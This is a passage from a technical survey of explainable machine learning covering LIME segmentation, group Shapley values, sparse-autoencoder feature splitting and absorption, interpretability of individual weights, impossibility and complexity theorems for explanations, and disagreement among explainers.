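| Text boxes, background as one piece | 0.88 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Text boxes, background in a 4 × 4 grid | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| Text boxes, background in a 30 × 10 grid | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.09 |

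Agreement is the average rank correlation between repeated explanations of the same page. It falls as the grid gets finer, because LIME has to estimate more coefficients. The faithfulness scores are harder to interpret, because they depend heavily on how a method treats the background as well as on the size of the pieces. Adding the background as a single extra piece cut the insertion score from 0.76 to 0.18, although the text boxes stayed the same.

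The choice of pieces also affected whether LIME exposed a known flaw in the data. Many of the documents carry identification codes that give away their type, and earlier studies had found that classifiers lose accuracy when the codes are covered. Telnoff and colleagues examined 60 documents and found that LIME ranked the code first in 15 of them when the pieces were text boxes. With SLIC superpixels, the code was among the top five pieces in only 5 of those 15, and its average rank in the other 10 was about 39.

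The researchers blame SLIC's coarseness, but it must have divided one page into at least 71 pieces, because the code ranked 71st there. The problem is where SLIC draws boundaries, since it tends to merge a small code with the paper around it. The comparison also somewhat favours text boxes, because the researchers chose the 15 documents using the text-box results and did not look for codes that only SLIC had found.

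Explanations of text can similarly use words or whole sentences as units. Deleting "not" from "This movie is not bad" reverses its meaning, so a word-level explainer can detect how much that word matters. But deleting single words often leaves text that nobody would write. Deleting a whole sentence usually leaves normal text, but doesn't show which word in the sentence mattered.

### Scoring a group of features

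Adding up the scores of individual features can give the wrong importance for a group, as in the lender's formula. The table shows how far the expected score falls from 8 when we hide some of our applicant's features and average over people who match the applicant on the rest.

| Group | Hiding each feature alone | Sum | Hiding both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan size and guarantor | 3 and 3 | 6 | 3 |
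| Home ownership and savings | 0.04 and 2 | 2.04 | 5 |

The first sum counts the interaction twice. The second is too low because almost every applicant with savings of 2 owns a home, so hiding home ownership alone loses very little information.

SHAP avoids both errors here, since its values add up to 3 for the first pair and 5 for the second. Marginal and conditional SHAP divide the 5 points differently between home ownership and savings, but grouping the two features removes this disagreement. *groupShapley* (2021) analyses models that add up a separate function for each group, where the groups are independent of each other. Under these conditions, the value function splits into one part per group, so adding up the members' SHAP values gives the same total as treating the group as one player.

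In other models, the two totals can differ. Chen, Chen and Ye (2024), in *Why Groups Matter*, give an example from credit scoring:

f = σ(x1 + 2·x2 + x3 − 10)

Here x1 counts payments less than three months late, x2 counts payments more than three months late, x3 is income, and σ turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1. For a customer with the values (0, 40, 20), compared with a baseline of zeros, either x2 or x3 alone is enough to push the output to almost 1, so SHAP gives each 0.5.

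Now suppose the bank records the total number of late payments instead of x1, and adjusts the formula so that every output stays the same. The customer's values become (40, 40, 20). Any one of the three is now enough, so each gets a third of the credit. The two payment features together get 0.67 instead of 0.5, even though only the way the payments are recorded has changed. Treating payment history as one player gives it 0.5 in both cases. Adding up the payment features' integrated gradients also gives the same total in both cases.

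*Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) defines a group's attribution as the sum of its members' values. This is convenient for gene-expression data, which can have a huge number of features, but the totals may depend on how someone encoded the data.

*Shapley Sets* (2023) goes further and always gives features that interact, whether in the model or in the data, a single shared credit. Our applicant gets 3 points for loan size and guarantor together, and 5 for home ownership and savings together. The explanation is short and avoids an arbitrary split, but an auditor can't tell from it whether the formula uses home ownership.

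In *Sum-of-Parts*, You, Qu and colleagues (2023) prove that groups of features are sometimes necessary. If loan size and guarantor both start at zero, adding either of the applicant's values alone doesn't change the score, but adding both raises it by 3. Separate contributions a and b would need a = 0, b = 0 and a + b = 3, which is impossible. A single contribution of 3 for the pair has no error. For any polynomial, one group per term is enough, so three are enough for the lender's formula. The proof doesn't give a method for finding the groups in a network whose formula is unknown, so You and colleagues train an additional network to choose them.

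### Single weights and neurons

The smallest unit inside a model is a single weight. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (July 2026) asked for how many weights one can briefly describe when they matter, in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*. They studied the sparse Python model from Gao and colleagues; a sparse and a dense model of the same design, both trained on simple stories; and Pythia-70m, a small dense model trained on general text.

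For each sampled weight, they set it to zero and found the places in a text where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote up to 100 candidate rules for those places, such as "the current token is a digit". To score a rule, let E0 be the model's normal prediction error, Eoff the error with the weight removed everywhere, and Erule the error when the weight is put back only where the rule applies. The first check is

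recovery = 1 − (Erule − E0) / (Eoff − E0)

The second, called inverse, is the same calculation with the weight put back only where the rule does *not* apply. A good rule has a recovery near 1 and an inverse near 0. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim required a recovery of at least 0.75 and an inverse of at most 0.25. They also rejected rules that applied to more than half of all tokens.

| Model | Passed on the same text | Passed on new text | Passed reliably on ten new samples |
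|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37% | 35% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, stories | 21% | 17% | 9.6% |
| Dense, stories | 13% | 9% | 1.5% |
| Dense, Pythia-70m | 12% | 5% | 0.4% |

The dense story model is the best control because it differs from its partner only in lacking the sparsity constraint. On the strictest test, the share of interpretable weights was about six times as large in the sparse model as in the dense one. The four models ranked in the same order whichever of four language models wrote the rules, but the pass rates varied by up to 30 percentage points, so they partly measure the rule writer's skill. The paper's abstract gives a range of 12 to 31% for sparse models, which matches none of these columns.

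The paper also concludes that the great majority of parameters in the sparse models have an explanation. This is true only because the count includes weights that are exactly zero, which make up 98 to 99% of the total. Most of the nonzero weights still have no reliable rule.

Some rules fail because the language they are written in is too limited. For example, one weight helps the Python model avoid closing a string too early. The best rule that looked only at the current token scored −0.98, but a rule that could look back up to eight tokens scored 0.83. The method could not handle rules about meaning, such as whether a phrase refers to a person. Even a rule that passes only describes when a weight matters, without explaining what the weight computes.

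A neuron combines many weights, and a label can hide what each one does. One neuron in the sparse story model looks like a detector of speech verbs such as "whispered". Of its 20 strongest input weights, six respond to speech verbs, while others lower its activation after verbs like "thought" or respond to commas and full stops. Not all of these rules passed the checks individually, but they describe the neuron in more detail than the label "speech verbs" does.

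In ordinary dense models, neurons are often poor units for a different reason. Many respond to several unrelated things, although Barez and colleagues describe early studies that found single neurons tracking quotation marks or brackets. The usual explanation is superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. The features then have to share neurons, and researchers train sparse autoencoders to separate them.

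### Splitting and absorption

An autoencoder with a larger dictionary often replaces one feature, such as "maths", with several narrower ones, such as "algebra" and "geometry". Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, measured this feature splitting using the first letters of words in the language model Gemma-2-2B. In one dictionary of about 16,000 features, they found one feature for words starting with "l" and another for words starting with "L". A classifier using both features recognised the letter noticeably better than one using either alone, but for the letter N, a second feature made almost no difference.

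This split is harmless, since both halves are easy to recognise. Other splits may reveal nothing about the model, because an autoencoder can split features even when there is no finer structure to discover. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment with artificial data from two clusters, where a dictionary of 1,000 features achieved a lower training loss than the best dictionary of two.

Absorption is harder to notice. Chanin and colleagues found a feature that seemed to mean "starts with S" and was active on most such words, but not on "short". Instead, a separate feature for "short" was active and also carried the first-letter information. Removing that feature sharply reduced the model's preference for the correct letter, but not if its "starts with S" component had been taken out first.

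The autoencoder's sparsity penalty explains this. Representing "short" with a "short" feature and a "starts with S" feature, each at strength 1, incurs a penalty of 2λ. If the "short" feature includes the "starts with S" direction, it can give the same reconstruction alone, with a penalty of λ. The general feature then stays inactive on words whose specific features include its direction. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) points out that absorption is a kind of splitting, in which the general feature comes to mean "starts with S, but is not one of the words that have their own feature".

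Absorption affected up to about 35% of the cases that a simple classifier got right, and it was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. The measure relies on hand-set thresholds and covers only first letters. Chanin and colleagues think it underestimates the problem, because it ignores cases where several features share the absorbed information. Anyone using a feature to detect something such as deception should test it on cases where it ought to be active, and not only read the texts that activate it most.

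### Why no dictionary size is known to be right

If some dictionary size were correct, its features would be complete, and none of them would break down further. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested both properties in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. When they moved features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one, the reconstruction error fell by about 10%, so the smaller dictionary had lacked some information. They then trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of a large dictionary. It explained about 55% of their variance using roughly four simpler components for each feature. In related work, a feature for "Einstein" broke down into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E".

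Shi and colleagues caution that the second test shows how the directions can be broken down, but not whether the model uses the parts. Smaller dictionaries tend to merge features that often occur together, so they aren't safer. Standard scores may not show which size is better. On models trained to play board games, dictionaries of 4,096 and 8,192 features had indistinguishable scores on tests that didn't use the true state of the board, but the larger ones captured that state better. Leask and colleagues suggest choosing the size to suit the task. This is sensible, but it means that two careful researchers can give different lists of what a model represents.

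This problem also affects circuits whose nodes are autoencoder features, since splitting one feature adds nodes to the graph. A circuit is also short partly because it covers only one behaviour, and the same weights may contribute to others.

### Concepts that people can name

Another approach starts with concepts that people already have. Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026), in *ConEx*, ask a language model for the visible attributes of a class, such as "yellow beak" for a hornbill, and use a segmentation model to find them in images. For each concept k, they calculate a direction in the classifier's activations:

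vk = (mean activation for segments showing k) − (mean activation for segments showing other concepts)

The direction shows where the concept appears in a new image. The concept's weight is the relative drop in the class's probability when that area is hidden.

For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs, ConEx's maps had an insertion score of 59.1, compared with 54.8 for Grad-CAM and 47.0 for SHAP. They also did best on deletion. This shows that concept-based explanations need not be less faithful than pixel maps, although the deletion test favours ConEx because ConEx also sets its weights by hiding parts of the image.

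The vocabulary is a more serious limitation, because a language model asked to describe a hornbill is unlikely to suggest a watermark. Elisha and colleagues say their maps are good at excluding spurious correlations, but if the classifier relies on a watermark, a faithful explanation has to mention it.

The concepts in an explanation can also depend on a setting. *UFO* (2023) lets the user adjust how faithful and how understandable an explanation should be. With the faithfulness setting unchanged, a scene classifier's top concepts for homes and hotels were "bed, towel, floor" at the most understandable setting and "table tennis, blind, bread" at the least understandable. A reader shown only the first list would probably find it convincing.

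### Detail against length

Explanations written in finer units can follow a model more closely, but they are longer. *An Additive Instance-Wise Approach to Multi-class Model Interpretation* (2022) compares fine and coarse units fairly directly, using one explainer on small images of digits and clothes. Selecting 400 single pixels gave a faithfulness of 97.3% for digits and 97.6% for clothes, while selecting 8 square patches, which cover 392 pixels, gave 94.6% and 92.2%. The finer explanation was 3 to 5 points more faithful but named 50 times as many pieces. The extra length may matter little in a picture, where people can take in hundreds of pixels at a glance, but it matters much more for weights, because a sparse transformer has tens of thousands of nonzero weights, too many for anyone to read a rule for each.

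Experiments with people have not settled which size of unit is most useful. In *Interpreting Vision and Language Generative Models with Semantic Visual Priors* (2023), participants rated the completeness of explanations for 40 images, and superpixels averaged almost the same score (2.48) as regions derived from the model's own features (2.50). In a study of 20 people, *LIMEcraft* (2021) found that users particularly liked choosing their own superpixels, but people who do this may overlook evidence they don't expect, such as an identification code. Elisha and colleagues asked 58 people to match a highlighted area to one of five concepts. Participants were right 72% of the time with ConEx and 58% and 34% of the time with two other concept methods, but the study didn't test pixel maps. None of these studies varied the size of the units while measuring both faithfulness and how well people could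 use the explanations.

An explanation of a long text can use fine units only where they are likely to matter. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (2024) introduced MExGen, a method for doing this. The version in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) scores every sentence, picks the highest-ranked one and then scores the words within it. For a passage of 20 sentences with 20 words each, that means about 40 scores instead of 400. But it never scores individual words in the other sentences, so it can miss a decisive one.

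## What has been proved about the trade-offs

Most of the evidence on these trade-offs comes from experiments, and the results might differ for another model or dataset. A theorem, by contrast, holds for every model that meets its assumptions. Researchers have proved theorems about what a person can learn from a local explanation and how long a computer needs to find an explanation.

### Whether the reader learns anything new

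Suppose the lender tells our applicant that the score is 8, and that marginal SHAP assigns 1.5 points to loan size, 1.5 to the guarantor, 1 to home ownership and 4 to savings. An applicant who already knows that the model has the form a·x1·x2 + b·x3 + c·x4 can work out the whole formula, because only a = 3, b = 1 and c = 2 give these values. Without that knowledge, many other models fit, including

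g = 1.5·(1 + x1 − x1²) + 1.5·x2 + x3 + 2·x4

This model also gives our applicant a score of 8 and the same four SHAP values. But if the loan size rises from 1 to 2, the score goes up by 3 points under the lender's formula and down by 3 under g.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, a paper first posted in 2025 and revised in November 2026, build a general definition on this idea. They start with a class F of models that the user considers possible, then narrow it down twice:

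F_predict = the models in F that give the case x the same prediction as f

F_explain = the models in F_predict for which the explanation of x is also correct

An explanation is non-trivial if F_explain is smaller than F_predict, but this is a very weak condition. For example, the gradient of a decision tree is zero almost everywhere, so a user who learns that it is zero can rule out only trees with a split exactly at the applicant's values.

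The definition of "informative" is stricter and requires the explanation to restrict what the model might do with other cases. Formally, if n other cases are drawn at random, there must be a probability above zero that some model in F_predict gives them a combination of predictions that no model in F_explain can match. "Explaining" a score of 8 by repeating that it is 8 is perfectly faithful to the model but uninformative.

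Whether an explanation is informative therefore depends on what the user already knows:

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model may be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function, even one with a limit on its slope | The user also knows a limit on how fast the slope changes |
| Marginal SHAP | A tree of any depth, or a sum of such trees with one feature each | The user knows a limit on the tree's depth |
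| Anchor with precision below 100% | A tree of any depth | The user knows a limit on the tree's depth |
| Anchor with precision of 100% | – | The model is any tree |
| Counterfactual, not necessarily the nearest | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function | The user knows a limit on the tree's depth, or knows both a limit on the slope and the counterfactual's score |
| Nearest counterfactual | – | The model is any tree or any continuous function |

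The result for sums of one-feature trees is surprising because marginal SHAP recovers each feature's contribution exactly in an additive model. But if the savings curve can jump up and down without limit, knowing its height at savings of 2 doesn't help predict its height at 2.1.

A perfect anchor and a nearest counterfactual are informative because each guarantees the same decision throughout a region. The versions in normal use don't guarantee this, because the anchor method usually requires only 95% precision, and practical searches for counterfactuals stop at a nearby point that may not be the nearest.

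Günther and colleagues prove that when one gradient, SHAP explanation or ordinary counterfactual is uninformative, any finite number of them is too. The same is true of imperfect anchors, as long as they don't overlap. This casts doubt on trying to understand a complex model by collecting thousands of SHAP values. However, the theorem concerns what the user can rule out with certainty, and Günther and colleagues leave open whether many explanations could make some models much less likely.

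### How the proofs work

The proof for gradients is easy to picture with one feature. A graph plots the score against loan size, with a dot at our applicant, who knows the curve's height and slope there. We can draw any other curve through the dot, with any slope, and pick a thousand other loan sizes at which to compare predictions. There is always a gap, however small, between the dot and the nearest of these sizes. Inside that gap, we can replace a piece of the second curve with a piece of the first and smooth the joins.

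The spliced curve has the right height and slope at the dot, but matches the second curve at all thousand loan sizes. So the slope at the dot doesn't rule out any combination of predictions at those sizes.

A limit on how fast the slope can change prevents this trick. If the slope can change by at most 2 per unit of loan size, the curve needs at least 3 units to go from a slope of −3 to 3. The splice no longer fits into a small gap, so the slope at the dot restricts the predictions nearby.

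The proof for SHAP uses the fact that our applicant's SHAP values depend only on the model's average prediction and its predictions for inputs that share at least one exact feature value with the applicant. If every feature is continuous, a random applicant almost never shares one. A deep tree can then put each other applicant in a separate tiny leaf and predict anything for them without changing our applicant's SHAP values. The theorem assumes continuous features, so it doesn't directly cover the lender's data, in which half of all applicants have a guarantor.

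SHAP becomes informative for trees of limited depth because they can have only a limited number of leaves. But a tree of depth 20 can have more than a million leaves, and the proof guarantees a restriction only once there are at least that many cases to fit. An explanation can therefore count as informative and still have no practical use. Günther and colleagues accept this and describe informativeness as necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation.

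### Guessing the direction of an effect

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, had already proved a result about more specific questions, such as whether a larger loan would raise or lower the score. It covers attribution methods, including SHAP and integrated gradients, that have two properties: the contributions add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline, and in an additive model each feature's contribution depends only on that feature's curve.

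They show that, for a flexible enough class of models, any contribution is compatible with any behaviour close to the case. The model g above is an example for one contribution. It follows that no rule for reading the attributions can beat guessing in the worst case:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the rule's lowest probability of detecting a fall in the score, across all models in which the score falls. Specificity is its lowest probability of avoiding a false alarm, across all models in which the score rises. If a rule's sensitivity is at least 80%, it raises a false alarm about 80% of the time for some models. A user who ignores the attribution and says "the score falls" 80% of the time does equally well.

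This theorem covers fewer methods than the work of Günther and colleagues. It concerns particular questions about the model, whereas their work concerns whether the user can rule out anything at all. The two papers' results on gradients are both right, though they seem to conflict. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that gradients correctly identify the effect of small enough changes, while Günther and colleagues class gradients as uninformative for the same kinds of function. A gradient is exact at the applicant's own values, but the definition of "informative" considers only other randomly drawn cases, which are always some distance away.

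Bilodeau and colleagues also tested whether the problem occurs in ordinary trained networks. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, and took 20 test cases from each dataset. They moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range, and checked whether the attributions had indicated either the direction of the effect or whether it was large. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in accuracy in almost all the experiments. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing.

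Without these experiments, someone could dismiss the theorem as a statement about strange functions that nobody would train. The experiments also suggest that networks trained on tabular data are often smoother than the theorem allows, since gradients could not have worked so well otherwise.

SHAP is meant to explain how a prediction differs from the average, not to predict the effect of a small change, but people also use it to predict such effects. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the outcome measure.

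Their own advice is to decide on the question first and then query the model directly. Suppose its output can change by at most L for each unit of a feature, and we want to detect an effect of size ε within a distance δ. With n random queries, the chance of detecting it is

1 − (1 − 2ε/(L·δ))^n

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five queries give a 92% chance of detection. If the effect may depend on ten features together, about 20,000 are needed. The method never gives a false positive, but its detection rate depends on knowing L, so it too requires some information about how stable the model is.

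Another impossibility result applies to models that change when retrained. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated. For example, the two models of the lender's profits described earlier have nearly equal accuracy, but one uses savings and not home ownership, while the other uses home ownership and not savings. If retraining can produce either model, any fixed order of the two features is wrong for one of them. The core proof is four lines long, and the researchers checked it in Lean, a language for computer-verified proofs. A user can avoid the contradiction by ranking the two features as tied, but the ranking is then no longer complete.

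### The smallest set of features that settles a decision

A *local sufficient reason* is a set of features for which one applicant's values guarantee the decision, whatever values the other features take. It is much like an anchor with a precision of 100%. A *global sufficient reason* is a set of features that does this for every applicant, so the remaining features never affect any decision. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) also defines probabilistic versions of both.

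Suppose the lender records loan size and savings only as high (+1) or low (−1), and approves every score above 0. An applicant with +1 for all four features scores 6. Loan size and guarantor are not a sufficient reason, because the score drops to 0 if the other two features change to −1. If we add either home ownership or savings to the reason, the score stays above 0 whatever the value of the remaining feature. This applicant therefore has two smallest sufficient reasons, each with three features. The only global sufficient reason contains all four, because each feature can change the decision for some applicant.

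Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) connect the two kinds of reason in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*. They call a set of features contrastive for an input if changing those features can change the decision. A global sufficient reason must include at least one feature from every contrastive set of every input. Otherwise, we could keep all its features fixed and still change the decision.

In their example, the contrastive sets are {1, 2}, {2, 3, 4} and {4, 5, 6}. No feature is in all three, so we need at least two features. Feature 2 is in the first two sets and feature 4 is in the last two, so {2, 4} is a smallest answer.

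The pairs {1, 4}, {2, 5} and {2, 6} would work equally well. But the same paper proves that a model has only one minimal global sufficient reason, so no real model could have exactly this list of contrastive sets. If changing features 1 and 2 together flips a decision, changing them one at a time must flip it at one of the two steps, so for some input a single feature is enough to flip the decision. The example shows how to choose a set that includes at least one feature from every contrastive set, but in a real model the minimal global sufficient reason consists of every feature that can flip some decision by itself.

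### When local explanations are harder to find than global ones

Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if some method solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. P is the class of yes-or-no problems with such a method. NP is the class in which a computer can verify a "yes" in polynomial time given the right evidence, and coNP is the same for a "no". The complete problems of a class are its hardest ones. Most researchers believe that P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it. If they are right, no polynomial-time method solves any NP-complete or coNP-complete problem.

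Bassan, Amir and Katz use these classes to measure how hard it is to find the smallest sufficient reason:

| Model | Local | Global | The difference is real if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | Polynomial time | coNP-complete | P ≠ NP |
| Decision tree | NP-complete | Polynomial time | P ≠ NP |
| Neural network | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | coNP-complete | NP ≠ coNP |

The class Σ₂ᵖ contains the problems that would be in NP if we had a tool that instantly solved any problem in coNP. The assumption NP ≠ coNP is stronger than P ≠ NP, and neither has been proved.

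Linear classifiers are easy to explain locally because we can calculate how much the score could fall if each feature were free to change. We fix the features with the largest possible falls, one at a time, until changing the rest can't reverse the decision. A global explanation requires knowing whether a feature ever affects the decision, which can depend on whether the other features can add up to an exact total. Suppose a model approves a total of 25 or more. A feature that adds 1 point matters only if the other features can add up to exactly 24. If they are worth 7, 11 and 18 points, no combination does, so the feature never matters. With many features, checking this becomes the subset-sum problem, which is known to be computationally hard.

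In a decision tree, it is easy to check whether a given set of features is sufficient for one case. However, the number of minimal sufficient sets can grow exponentially with the number of features, and the smallest may be hard to find. Only one minimal set is sufficient for every case, so we can find it by starting with all the features and removing them one at a time, in any order, whenever the rest remain sufficient. A neural network also has only one such set, but even checking whether a given set is sufficient is coNP-complete.

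These results show that a single decision can be harder to explain than a whole model, contrary to the natural assumption, but this is not always so. For a neural network, it is easy to tell whether a feature is necessary for one decision but hard to tell whether it is necessary for all of them. If we instead count how many settings of the other features preserve the decision, the local and global problems are equally hard for each type of model.

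These results also measure computation, not a reader's effort. A person can read all the weights of a small linear classifier, even though it counts as hard to explain globally. With 20 features, there are only about a million sets of features to check, which is feasible for a small tree.

### Shapley values and ensembles

The choice between marginal and conditional SHAP also affects how hard the values are to compute. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* that exact marginal SHAP values take polynomial time to compute for linear regression, decision trees and sums of trees, even for some distributions with correlated features. Conditional SHAP is NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP) for the same models when we take the distribution directly from a dataset. Unless P = NP, no fast method can always produce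 the true conditional values, which helps to explain why the fast path-dependent version of TreeSHAP gives different values.

The difficulty of computing SHAP also depends heavily on whether an ensemble adds up its trees' scores or lets the trees vote. For a voting ensemble, SHAP is NP-hard even with a single reference case. The proof uses 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some setting of yes-or-no variables satisfies a list of short conditions. For a list of three conditions, we build one tree per condition, which votes yes if its condition holds and an extra feature is switched on. We then add two trees that always vote no. The ensemble needs three of its five votes to say yes, so all three conditions must hold. The extra feature has a Shapley value above zero only if some setting satisfies the whole list. A method that always computed this value quickly could therefore solve 3-SAT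 quickly, which is impossible if P ≠ NP.

In practice, SHAP software usually avoids this problem by explaining an ensemble's total score rather than the class derived from it. Marzouk and colleagues also prove that SHAP values are hard to compute for several kinds of neural network, even in very simple settings.

Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, examine how the number and size of the models in a voting ensemble affect how hard it is to explain. Checking a sufficient reason or finding the fewest features that could change the decision is easy for a single linear classifier, but both tasks become hard with two if P ≠ NP. For tree ensembles with a fixed number of trees, however, four of the five kinds of explanation in the study take polynomial time to compute, including Shapley values for independent features. The exception is the smallest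 sufficient reason, which is hard to find even for one tree.

But "polynomial" is misleading here, because the running time grows roughly as m^k for k trees with m leaves each. Three trees with 64 leaves each need about 262,000 steps, and ten need about 10^18. Bassan and colleagues show that any method must have the number of trees in the exponent if the complexity classes FPT and W[1] differ, which is a separate unproved assumption.

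One recommendation is to use a few deep trees rather than many shallow ones when explanations matter. This makes the computation easier, but deep trees are harder for people to read, and limiting a tree's depth is what makes SHAP informative for it.

### How far the theorems reach

A hardness theorem shows that every method is slow for some models, but a particular model may still be easy. Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026), in *Verified SHAP*, take advantage of this to calculate guaranteed bounds on a neural network's SHAP values. Their algorithm divides the combinations of known features into groups, and uses tools from neural-network verification to bound a feature's contribution within each group. It keeps splitting groups until the bounds are tight enough. If a group fixes s features, r of them as known and the rest as unknown, its total weight in the Shapley formula is

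1 / [ (s + 1) · C(s, r) ]

We can do the same by hand for our applicant's loan size. Before any split, its contribution lies between 0 and 3 points, so its SHAP value does too. We then split the eight combinations of other features by whether the guarantor is known, which gives two groups with a weight of 1/2 each. The contribution is always 3 when the guarantor is known and always 0 when it isn't, so one split is enough to show that the SHAP value is exactly 1.5.

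The algorithm still takes exponential time in the worst case. Boetius and colleagues report that it can handle search spaces orders of magnitude larger than earlier exact methods could, but they describe it as only a first step.

The difficulty of computing exact SHAP values is a weak argument against using SHAP, because most users don't need exact values. In the 3-SAT proof, the hard part is telling zero from a tiny positive number. With 20 variables and one satisfying setting in which ten of them are true, the extra feature's Shapley value is about 0.00000026. An explainer that samples combinations would report roughly zero, which would be good enough for most purposes.

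The theorems on informativeness still matter when explanations are approximated. Günther and colleagues assume perfectly calculated explanations, and an estimate of an uninformative explanation is no more informative than the exact version. These theorems are the more serious problem for someone who has to rely on a SHAP value or an ordinary counterfactual.

Informative explanations can also be hard to compute. Perfect anchors and nearest counterfactuals are informative even for very complex trees because they guarantee something about a region of inputs. For neural networks and voting ensembles, the closest equivalents in the complexity results are checking a sufficient reason, which is coNP-complete, and finding the fewest features that could change the decision, which is NP-complete. Both problems are easy for a single decision tree, but a single tree may be less accurate.

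This work mostly doesn't cover language models. Günther and colleagues consider only tabular data and leave text for future research. Marzouk and colleagues prove hardness for recurrent networks, which process text one piece at a time, but not for transformers. These papers don't prove that larger and more flexible models have similar problems, though it is reasonable to expect that they do.

For tabular models, Günther and colleagues suggest giving users information about the model's stability or complexity along with the explanation. The lender could tell our applicant that, for loan sizes from 0 to 2, each extra unit adds between 2.5 and 3.5 points if nothing else changes. The applicant could then rule out g, which they could not do from the SHAP values alone. For a neural network, the lender would have to prove such a statement with verification tools like those Boetius and colleagues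 use, which can be slow. A statement about a smaller range of loan sizes may be easier to prove but would give the applicant less information.

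## Testing explainers against one another

Two explainers applied to the same prediction often give different explanations, and a user must decide which to rely on. Researchers have measured how often this happens and designed tests for comparing explainers, but the tests can also give conflicting results.

### The disagreement problem

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several explainers on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. All but one thought that the raw numbers from different explainers were not comparable. They instead looked at which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign.

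The researchers based six measures on these answers. Four of them compare the k most important features in each explanation:

- Feature agreement is the share of the top k that both lists contain.
- Sign agreement counts only shared features with the same sign.
- Rank agreement counts only shared features in the same position.
- Signed rank agreement requires the same sign and position.

The other two compare the order of any chosen set of features. One is the rank correlation, and the other is the share of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order.

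For our applicant, the gradient of the lender's formula is 3 for loan size, 3 for the guarantor, 1 for home ownership and 2 for savings. Marginal SHAP gives 1.5, 1.5, 1 and 4. The top three features are the same and all are positive, so feature agreement and sign agreement are both 1. But savings come third by gradient and first by SHAP, and if we list tied features in the order of the formula, none of the three has the same position in both lists, so rank agreement is 0. Both explanations are still correct, because the gradient describes the effect of small changes to the application, while SHAP divides the score among the features.

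Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient-based methods. For a neural network trained on COMPAS data about defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of explainers had negative rank correlations for several defendants. On news articles, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs. On photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP used the same superpixels and had a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, had a pixel-by-pixel correlation of 0.001.

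These rates are hard to interpret without knowing what chance would produce. The COMPAS data has seven features, and the researchers compared the top five. Two random lists of five would share 71% of their features on average, and never less than 60%. Rank agreement, by contrast, can understate similarity, because it counts a word that moves from fourth place to fifth as a complete mismatch.

In a second study, 25 researchers and engineers compared pairs of explanations and said which they would rely on. When they saw a disagreement, they chose Kernel SHAP 66.7% of the time and gradient × input 7.0% of the time. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or publication date, and another third were that an explanation matched their intuition. Intuition is a poor guide here because it would lead people to reject a faithful explanation of the pneumonia model that treats asthma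 as protective.

According to the paper's summary, practitioners in 86% of responses used arbitrary heuristics or did not know how to resolve disagreements. This figure comes from the 14 participants who had met the problem in their own work. Seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no method, and two suggested measuring fidelity.

Later studies also found disagreements, though not in every case. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) shows a diabetes prediction for which LIME counted the patient's body mass index as evidence for diabetes and SHAP counted it as evidence against. But *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) reports stable feature rankings from SHAP and LIME on an ordinary classification task, with a rank correlation of 0.86.

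*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explainers agree more. This would spare users some confusion, but two explainers can agree and both be wrong, so we have to compare an explanation with the model to find out whether it is right.

### Deleting and inserting features

The most common way to compare explainers is with the deletion and insertion tests described earlier. For images, *Human-Centered Explainable AI for TinyML Edge Devices* (2026) describes a version with 20 steps. Each step of the deletion test removes the next most important areas and records the model's score for the class it originally predicted. Each test's result is the area under its score curve, which should be small for deletion and large for insertion.

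Two related tests evaluate a set of features R that an explanation names as important. If s(x) is the model's score for the original input,

sufficiency = s(x) − s(only the features in R)

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(everything except R)

Low sufficiency is good because it means that the named features nearly reproduce the score by themselves. High comprehensiveness is good because it means that the score falls sharply without them. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that these two tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. The lender's formula provides an example if we delete a feature by setting it to its average of 0:

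| Features named | Score with only these | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Score without these | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan size and savings | 4 | 4 | 1 | 7 |
| Home ownership and savings | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 |

Home ownership does better on sufficiency because it adds a point on its own, while loan size does better on comprehensiveness because removing it also removes the guarantor's effect.

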